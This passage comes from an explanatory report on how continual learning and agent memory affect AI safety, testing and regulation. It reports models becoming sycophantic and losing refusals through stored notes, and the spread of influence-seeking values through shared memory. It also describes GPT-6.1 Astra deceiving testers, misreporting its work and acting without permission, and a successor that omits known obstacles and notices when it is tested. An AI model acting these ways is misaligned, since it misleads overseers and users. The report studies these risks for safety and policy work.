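Jain and colleagues also asked two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini, to explain policies on ten political topics, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. Giving a model the student's conversations made no significant difference on average. When the model could infer the student's politics very accurately from them, however, its explanations scored a quarter to half a point higher on a four-point scale than when it could infer nothing. Unlike flattery, which requires little knowledge of the user, adopting a user's politics requires the model to work out what they are.

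The study used a simple method to build profiles because companies do not give researchers direct access to the memory in their commercial chatbots. GPT 5.1's results show that a model can have a user's profile without becoming more agreeable, at least in this test. The GPT-4o update had also changed how that model used memory, and the increased agreeableness of the other models makes it a little more plausible that memory contributed to GPT-4o's flattery.

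### Conclusions that outlast a session

The agents in these experiments picked up habits from their records. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay in a series on agents that keep learning, makes the more speculative argument that agents could also revise their goals by reasoning about them. A chatbot without memory might conclude in one session that helpfulness should outrank caution, but it loses that conclusion when the session ends. An agent with lasting memory can save the conclusion and start its next session from it.

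The essay gives several reasons to expect such reasoning. An agent may have to rank conflicting goals, or act in situations where nobody has settled what people want. Developers may also encourage reflection, as Anthropic does in the document describing the values it wants its model Claude to hold. And new beliefs about the world can change an agent's values. The philosopher Derek Parfit, for example, came to believe that only psychological continuity makes someone the same person over time. He argued from this that it is incoherent to care greatly about one's own future while caring nothing for other people. A model that values conscious beings might similarly revise its values if it came to doubt that consciousness exists.

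Richard Ngo, whom the essay cites, uses the term "value systematization" for one likely result, in which an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. Utilitarians do something like this when they reduce many moral intuitions to maximising welfare. The process can lead to views that most people welcome, such as concern for animals, or to views that nearly everyone would find appalling.

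The main objection is that an agent can think about how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worth reaching, and developers may train it not to question its instructions. The essay argues in reply that difficult tasks force an agent to ask whether intermediate goals are worth pursuing, so it will at least be in the habit of questioning goals. It acknowledges that the agent might not question its highest goals, and that several other researchers disagree. No experiment discussed here has shown an agent reach new values by reasoning and keep them across sessions.

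Memory could shift a norm even without much reflection if an agent records some decisions and not others. Suppose a model refuses a borderline request 90 per cent of the time. Without memory, that rate stays the same however often people ask. Suppose instead that the agent saves a note whenever it complies, because it has found a method worth keeping, but saves nothing when it refuses. If it follows the note from then on, the chance that it has stopped refusing after n requests is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 65 per cent after ten requests and 99 per cent after 44. If such agents also recorded refusals and followed whichever decision came first, nine in ten would keep refusing.

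### Values passed between agents

When several agents share a memory store, one agent's conclusion can reach the others directly. Agents in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can already share a file called CLAUDE.md while working on the same task. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes this as an early example and predicts that future agents will share much larger memories, or even weight updates.

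Alex Mallen, whose argument the essay summarises, believes that some values would spread through such a store more than others. An agent that wants long-term influence has a reason to pass its values on to later agents and will try to do so, while an agent that only wants to finish its task has no such reason. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 agents want influence and each writes five notes a day promoting its values, while each of the other 990 writes one note about values every 100 days. The ten agents then write 50 such notes a day and the rest write about ten, so 1 per cent of the agents supply roughly 83 per cent of the notes. A similar imbalance arises when a few enthusiasts supply most of a chatbot's ratings.

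Mallen adds that most values of this kind are dangerous, because an agent that seeks lasting influence may come into conflict with the people who are supposed to control it. His argument requires at least one agent to acquire such values and later agents to adopt them from a note. Shao and colleagues' experiments partly support the second requirement, since their agents followed stored habits too readily, but a habit of granting refunds is very different from a wish for influence. Harmless values could also spread this way, for instance if an agent that cared about honesty left notes urging others to be honest. People who can read the store can work against the spread by deleting notes that promote values.

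The closest thing to field evidence is Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, which reports on "spiral personas", characters that chatbots adopted in long conversations with some users. These personas encouraged users to call them up in other chats, share "seed prompts" that would let other people do the same, and post descriptions of them online.

This is weak evidence that values spread between models. People did the copying, perhaps because they enjoyed the character or believed in it. We know only of cases that people chose to publicise, and there is no count of how often such a persona appeared and went no further. Similar personas may also arise independently in two strangers' chats, because the same weights may produce the same character whenever a conversation turns mystical. A better test would give some fresh chats a seed prompt and others an ordinary text of the same length,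 then compare how often the persona appeared and whether it tried to spread.

### Memory compared with weight updates

A norm saved in a note is easier to inspect than one learned through changes to the weights, because a person can read the note. But the owner of a dot cannot see its notes, and some future memory systems may store numbers instead of words. Even when people can read the notes, they may not be able to tell how the notes will affect the agent. A reviewer checking SE-Agent's programming strategies for dangerous content might have approved them all, and would have learned about the lost refusals only by testing the agent with those strategies in its context.

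Memory is also easier to undo. Emptying the store returns the model exactly to the behaviour it had at release, and deleting one bad note, unlike rolling back the weights, can leave the agent's other lessons intact. But the content of a deleted note may survive in a summary, an old conversation or a file, and the agent can learn the lesson again from there. Memory can also outlast the model that produced it. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, profiles drawn from conversations with GPT 4.1 Mini made Gemini and Claude more agreeable too. A developer who replaces a model but keeps the users' stored memories may therefore carry old drift into the new version.

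Weight updates can eventually move a model arbitrarily far from the version its developer tested. Notes should change its behaviour less, because the weights stay fixed and only the notes that fit in the context can affect its answers. The change can still be large, as shown by the fall in SE-Agent's refusal rate from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent. Notes also accumulate after the developer's safety training, so that training is no longer the last influence on the agent's behaviour. A developer can at least limit the size of the store and compare the agent's answers with those the same model gives with an empty store.

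Text has the disadvantage of being easy to copy. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* cites a scenario by the writer Egg Syntax in which an agent copies the files that define its personality and starts new agents from them. It would not have to steal the model's weights, which are much larger and usually well guarded. The essay still describes the greater danger as memories that agents share but people cannot read, and on the whole it favours learning through text. A shared weight update also spreads quickly, but only once the developer deploys it.

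### Private and shared stores

Private stores, like private adapters, largely prevent users from capturing anyone else's agent. They also prevent other users' feedback from correcting the agent. A user who dislikes criticism may teach an agent to stop offering it and then come to rely on the agent's approval, and the agent's notes will record that approval pleased the user.

The developer may not notice the problem because averages and standard tests can hide it, as with the chatbots that gave harmful advice only to the few users who rewarded it. Here, tests can miss it because a fresh test account has an empty store. To find such cases, the developer would have to run the tests with users' actual memories, which raises privacy problems, or compare each agent's answers with those it gives without its memory. Jain and colleagues suggest that models might make this comparison automatically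 and offer another point of view when it shows that they are agreeing too much.

Private memories can also reach a shared model through training. OpenAI may use chats and memories from personal ChatGPT accounts to improve its models, unless the user has turned this off. It does not directly use the notes from a dot's own research, according to Diario TI, but the information in them may become training data if it later enters an eligible conversation. A habit that developed between one user and one agent could then have some influence on the next release.

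Some products are designed so that an agent's users can share its memory. Kindo, which supplies AI agents to organisations, gives each person a private memory for ordinary chats, which they can view, edit and delete. Its agents can also have a memory shared by everyone who uses them, if both the organisation's administrator and the agent's author agree. What an agent learns in one employee's session can then affect a colleague's, which helps if it has learned a better way to search a database but does harm if it has learned a way around an approval step. This makes capture by users possible again, within a workplace. The administrator can refuse to allow shared memory, but preventing one busy employee from supplying most of the notes would require a separate limit.

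## What fixed releases make possible, and how laws rely on them

Comparing an agent's answers with and without its notes works only because the underlying model stays the same. Most other checks on language models also depend on fixed weights, including the tests developers run before a release and the reports they publish with it. Several laws now rely on those tests and reports.

### Tests, repeatable faults and rollback

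The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that if a model keeps learning after a government institute tests it, the institute's report still describes the tested version correctly, but eventually nobody uses that version.

A test result can become outdated even if the model still refuses the same requests. Before the release of CodeBot, the initiative's imaginary programming assistant, testers find that it has only a limited ability to exploit known security flaws. Over the next six months, it gets better at this by learning from security researchers who discuss such flaws for good reasons. In another scenario, CodeBot learns to recognise the formal, systematic questions typical of a test and answers them more cautiously than it answers ordinary users, so it would keep passing a test that no longer measured how it treats the public.

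In her 2025 conference talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Stephanie Chan applied the same argument to model cards, which she compared to nutrition labels. The results on a card come from a fixed model at release, and full testing costs too much to repeat continually. She added that the seriousness of the problem depends on the number of models and on how often and how much they update. In one of her scenarios, each of the 500 largest American companies has its own model, updated every minute, which would create 720,000 new versions a day. In another, half the world's adults each have a personal assistant that keeps learning about them, making roughly three billion separate models. No institute could test them one by one, so testers would have to examine the method of updating.

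Fixed weights also let engineers reproduce a fault. If a user reports dangerous medical advice, an engineer can load the same version, supply the same conversation and repeat the request a thousand times, since answers vary by chance. This shows how common the fault is and, later, whether a repair has worked. If the model has changed since the report, a good answer is weak evidence about the original fault. The Oxford initiative adds that it also becomes harder to tell whether the original training, the later learning or both caused the harm, which would complicate any claim for damages.

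A developer could keep this benefit without fixed releases by saving every checkpoint and recording which one answered each user. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, so saving it every five hours would fill about 29 terabytes a month. A large company can easily afford that. But if the weights changed after every exchange, the developer could save only occasional checkpoints and would have to rerun the logged updates to recover the versions in between.

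Rolling back a model requires an earlier version known to be sound. OpenAI had one when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. A model that has drifted for six months may have hundreds of saved earlier versions, but if only the first was thoroughly tested, the developer has to go back to that one.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

A fixed release also requires someone to decide whether the public should get it. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026, but shelved it in late September after internal tests. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave a false account of what it had or had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this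 could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

The decision applied to only one version. A day later OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model that had improved on its predecessor in the same kind of test, as thezvi noted. Customers who wanted the stronger model could keep using GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after it shelved version 6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

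OpenAI could see the problem because it was comparing two very different versions. If the same change had arrived through updates every five hours over 50 days, each of the 240 updates would have contributed only a tiny part of it. Tests that compared each checkpoint with the next would probably have found nothing.

The episode is weaker evidence that release decisions are good ones. OpenAI set the standard and judged the results itself, and neither Reuters nor Bloomberg gives rates of deception for the two models. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's report on the replacement, version 6.2. The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI had held back version 6.1 partly because of how it reported on its work. The fault in 6.2 may have been much milder, but OpenAI evidently decided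 it could release a model that was worse than GPT-6 Astra in this respect. It also found that the new models resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) less well than before, and adjusted their refusals in response.

Such a choice may be wrong, but it is a policy decision, which people can examine and dispute. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports findings for a named version and has its own change log. The company also makes some of these decisions before public release. GPT-6 Astra had to pass an alignment test before OpenAI's staff could use it, and OpenAI checks new models against jailbreaks it found in earlier testing.

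### The advantage of coming last

A developer normally applies its safety training near the end, after the model has learned most of its skills, and then freezes the weights, so nothing afterwards can overwrite that training. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this a last-mover advantage and argues that learning after release would remove it. The model would in effect go through another stage of training, in which doing well at its assigned job replaces the developer's aims. The essay compares this to how jobs change people. People who bill by the hour can become less honest about how they spend their time, and salespeople often get better at manipulating others.

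Developers would also lose some of the benefit of filtering the pre-training data. A developer can leave out texts about dangerous pathogens, for example, so that the model never learns much about them. A fixed model can still read such a text if a user supplies it, but it can take in only a limited amount in one conversation. A model that keeps learning could learn the missing material after release. An attacker could supply it one piece at a time, which would be harder to detect than a whole file uploaded for fine-tuning.

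Developers could make safety training the last step again in every cycle. The essay suggests briefly training a model in its intended character each day before putting it back into service. Chan objects that this kind of training is a massive and expensive part of building a model and cannot be done repeatedly. That objection applies to the full procedure, but a short refresher may be enough. In experiments by Alssum and colleagues, a few hundred stored safety examples preserved almost all refusals through a round of harmless training. Nobody has published a test of whether daily refreshers would keep working for a year, especially if users were rewarding the model for giving in.

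Agents with long memories are harder to test before release, even if their weights never change. Developers can now use automated tools to test a model in thousands of invented situations. But to test how an agent will behave after months of work, they would also have to invent months of memories in which events plausibly follow from one another. The essay expresses doubt that this is practical, but is fairly optimistic that ordinary tests will be enough for agents that learn through text and can change only within limits.

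### Drawbacks of fixed versions

A fixed model goes out of date. If CodeBot's training ends in January, it won't cover a software library released in March, and CodeBot will repeat a mistake that its user has corrected many times. Search tools and notes help with the missing information and, to some extent, with the repeated mistakes, but they don't change the model's underlying tendencies.

Replacing a fixed model brings many changes at once. OpenAI's guidance for GPT-6 Astra said the model tended to use lists and tables, while GPT-6.2 Astra is briefer and more direct by default. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that OpenAI advised software developers to reconsider instructions such as "be concise" when they switched. A business that had tuned its instructions to the old model could find the new model's answers too short, but it would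 know to check for such problems when it switched. It would not know when to check if the model's style changed slightly every five hours.

Everyone who uses a fixed version also gets the same errors until the developer replaces it. Suppose a model gives 1,000 people a day the wrong advice about combining two medicines, and someone reports this on day 10 after release. If the next version is due on day 90, another 80,000 people will get the wrong advice. If the developer can retrain the model overnight, about 1,000 will get it. Rolling back to an earlier version doesn't help if that version makes the same mistake.

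In practice, a developer could act before day 90 by adding a warning to the system prompt or blocking the bad answer with a filter. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that quick retraining could be a more robust fix than changing the system prompt, because the model might also learn to handle similar cases. It concedes that methods for quickly teaching a model new skills may not work as well for teaching it norms.

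Quick repairs also don't require a model to learn from its users. A developer could release a small update every day using only examples that its own staff had chosen and checked. This would correct the advice about medicines just as fast, without letting anyone outside the company push the model's norms. The benefit of frequent updates is therefore a weak argument for training on unfiltered feedback. Only the commercial promise of learning on the job requires the model to learn from what users do.

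### What a gate compares

Cursor tests each new checkpoint of Composer before serving it. Whether such tests can prevent gradual losses depends on which model each checkpoint is compared with.

In an example with invented numbers, a newly released model refuses 95 per cent of the harmful requests in a test. The developer makes a new checkpoint every five hours, or 144 in 30 days. If a checkpoint passes whenever it scores no more than 0.1 percentage points below the previous one, the refusal rate can fall by 14.4 points in 30 days, to 80.6 per cent, without any checkpoint failing. If the developer instead compares every checkpoint with the released model and allows the same 0.1-point drop, no checkpoint that passes can score below 94.9 per cent.

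Ordinary tests are too imprecise to enforce a margin of 0.1 points. With 1,000 requests, chance alone typically moves a score near 95 per cent by about 0.7 points, and reducing this to 0.1 would take nearly 50,000 requests. A developer would more likely allow a loss of a full point. A gate that compares each checkpoint with the previous one would then let the model lose every refusal in 20 days.

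Testing against a fixed reference is much less vulnerable to noise, though not immune. Suppose the limit is one point below the released model's score and each test uses fresh requests. A checkpoint that has really lost two points will still pass about one time in nine, so a developer who keeps trying until something passes will soon approve one. A checkpoint that has lost five points will almost never pass. Test errors can therefore allow a loss of a point or two, but these losses cannot accumulate across updates.

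A single overall score can also hide a change. If 50 of the 1,000 requests concern malware, a model could stop refusing ten of them and start refusing ten on other subjects, and its score would stay the same. Separate limits for each subject would catch this, but with only 50 requests the noise rises to about three points.

A gate blocks updates but does not correct the pressure behind them. In the earlier example of a refusal rate drifting from 80 towards 40 per cent, the first update lowered the rate by 0.8 points. A gate with a one-point margin and a fixed reference would pass that update and reject the next. The model would then stop learning unless the developer added an anchor or removed the feedback that favoured fewer refusals. If the developer wanted a more lenient model, it would have to replace the reference, and someone would have to approve the change.

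Repeated testing creates another problem, which Chan considers specific to models that keep learning. A model tested at every update may adapt to the tests, especially if its results feed back into training. Even if the model never trains on the questions, choosing which of 144 checkpoints to serve each month favours those that happen to suit the test. Developers can respond by changing the questions regularly and keeping some tests out of routine use. Fixed releases can also be affected, since OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra had.

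### Distance limits, logs and separate parts

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists some further substitutes for the freeze, none of which it considers fully developed. One is to limit how far a model may move from the version testers examined, and to require a new evaluation if it moves further. The developer could estimate this distance with little computation by measuring divergence on reference prompts. But that measure misses hair-trigger models and does not distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones, so the limit is more useful as an alarm than as a standard of safety.

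The initiative also proposes detailed logs of what a model learned after release. After a failure, investigators could look for the update that preceded it and the users whose feedback went into that update. With saved checkpoints, the developer could return to the version before a hostile batch of ratings and repeat the later updates without that batch. The repair would be imperfect, because the later ratings were reactions to a model that the hostile batch had already changed. The logs would also raise the same privacy problem as replaying users' conversations.

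Another proposal is to build models with a stable part that holds the norms and a changeable part that learns. In a February 2026 version of *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan compares this to the philosopher W. V. Quine's picture of a person's beliefs as a web, in which experience changes the outer beliefs much more easily than those near the centre, such as the rules of logic. She asks whether existing methods, such as replay or elastic weight consolidation, could give a network a core that never changes. There is some evidence that fine-tuning mostly adds a thin layer around abilities a network already has. But a skill can depend on large parts of the network, which would make a norm difficult to isolate, and someone would still have to ensure that the core contained the right norms.

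Developers already have a simpler stable part, the classifier, which is a separate program that checks requests and answers while the model is in use. It can stay fixed while the model learns. Chan points out that one kind, called a probe, reads the model's internal activity and works about as well as a full language model doing the same job, but uses less computing power. However, a probe may need more upkeep than other classifiers because it relies on patterns inside the model, and an update to the weights could change what those patterns mean.

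Chan also suggests testing for properties that should stay constant even when the right answer changes. A self-driving car, for example, should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, whatever the laws are that year. A tester might check that a chatbot treats the same request alike in English and French. This would expose drift that affects one language more than the other, but a model that had stopped refusing requests in both languages would pass. Chan notes that nobody has yet applied classifiers or these consistency tests to models that keep learning, and that they would probably not be enough.

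The Oxford initiative compares today's tests to a driving test for a car that rebuilds its own engine afterwards. It hopes that testers will eventually be able to look inside the model. If researchers had identified, say, 50 internal features that produce refusals, a program could check after every update that all 50 still worked, and might detect damage before the model's answers changed. Current methods describe a network at one moment, and there are no tools for tracking such features through thousands of updates.

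A developer could avoid many of these difficulties by letting a model learn continually inside the company and releasing only tested snapshots to the public. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes this as plausible if competitors and regulators don't pressure companies to do otherwise. The developer would replace each snapshot with a newer one as often as it could complete its tests. The public would still use fixed releases, while the company's staff and perhaps a few trusted partners worked with the version that kept changing.

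### Medical devices

The EU AI Act contains provisions for systems that keep learning, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a fairly detailed procedure for approving future changes to medical devices that use AI. The Oxford initiative is therefore only partly right that current rules, including the Act, assume a line between development and deployment.

The maker of a medical device normally needs a new authorisation before making a significant change to it. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker describe future changes in its first application, so that the FDA can authorise them together with the device. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) considers these plans particularly useful for devices designed to evolve. The FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. Vecchione writes in *FDA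 issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that a plan should describe the changes, explain how the maker will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effects.

Suppose a program looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its maker could plan to retrain it every month on images from new scanners and to release each version only if it still found at least 90 per cent of the strokes in a fixed set of scans. The maker could then release any number of small updates under the plan without a new application. Looking for tumours as well would be a new use and would need a new application. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) mentions a flowchart in the guidance that helps makers decide which changes a plan covers.

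The guidance itself is advice, and the law firm Knobbe Martens points out that the FDA's guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities". The plans, however, have a basis in a 2022 law, and a maker who departs from an authorised plan may need a new authorisation. That law also contains a rule much like a gate with a fixed reference. A company can often get a device cleared by showing that it is equivalent to an older one. If the older device has changed under a plan, the company must compare its own device with the version the FDA originally cleared, so small changes to one device cannot become the starting point for the next.

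This approach suits a program that does one job and whose accuracy can be measured. Such a plan would be much harder to write for a general chatbot, because its maker cannot list in advance what millions of users will teach it. The maker could still set limits, such as a minimum refusal rate for certain requests, and promise to test every update against them.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or to assess people for loans. Before selling one, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements for accuracy, documentation, human oversight and other matters. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such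 as medical devices.

Under Article 43(4), a provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after sale, Article 43(4) does not count changes as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain how the provider will keep the system compliant as it changes.

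A provider can therefore make many small updates without a new assessment if it planned for them. The plan could be specific, like the one for the brain scan program, or it could try to cover almost anything the system might learn. A plan that broad would defeat the purpose of the rule, so regulators will have to decide how much detail to require.

Unplanned updates are harder to deal with because a thousand of them could together make a hiring system unfair to older applicants, even if each has too little effect to threaten compliance. The definition refers to "a change" and gives no method for adding changes up. A regulator could reasonably solve this by treating the whole difference from the assessed version as one change. Even without that reading, the provider must keep the system accurate and robust throughout its life, so the unfair system could break the Act even if no single update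 required a new assessment.

Article 15(4) requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs. This would cover a hiring system that learns from the careers of the people it recommended but never finds out how those it rejected would have done. The rule fits some kinds of norm drift less well. If users wanted fewer refusals from the start, whatever the model did, their feedback could make it refuse less often without any such loop. A few heavy users could also capture a system without one.

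Most chatbots are not high-risk systems in themselves, but the models behind them come under separate rules for general-purpose AI, which have applied since August 2025. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 treat the large pre-training run as the start of a model's lifecycle and any later development by the same provider, before or after release, as part of the same model. A provider could therefore update a model every five hours for a year without creating a new one under these guidelines.

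The provider must still keep the technical documentation up to date, including its test results. If the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, which it presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the provider must also assess and reduce those risks throughout the model's life. These rules apply to every version of the model, which suits continual learning fairly well, but they do not specify how many updates can pass before the provider must test again.

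The guidelines apply a different rule to another company that modifies the model. As a rule of thumb, that company becomes a provider in its own right if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. Live updates would rarely reach that level. If each used a hundred-thousandth of the original amount, a company updating every five hours would need about 19 years to reach a third, even if the Commission added all the updates together. The threshold measures only computing power, so a model could lose its refusals long before reaching it. Fine-tuning on ten examples was enough to undo most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals.

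### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting both the first training run and later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model of this size or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments in the report. The state does not approve the model or the report beforehand.

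SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". Instead, each large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it decides when a modification is big enough to require a new report. The developer must follow its own framework or risk a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

How SB 53 applies to many small updates depends largely on what each company writes in its framework. If the framework has the company compare each update only with the previous version, the company could change its model greatly over time without publishing another report. If it has the company measure all changes since the last report, the small updates will eventually add up to a substantial modification, which requires a new report.
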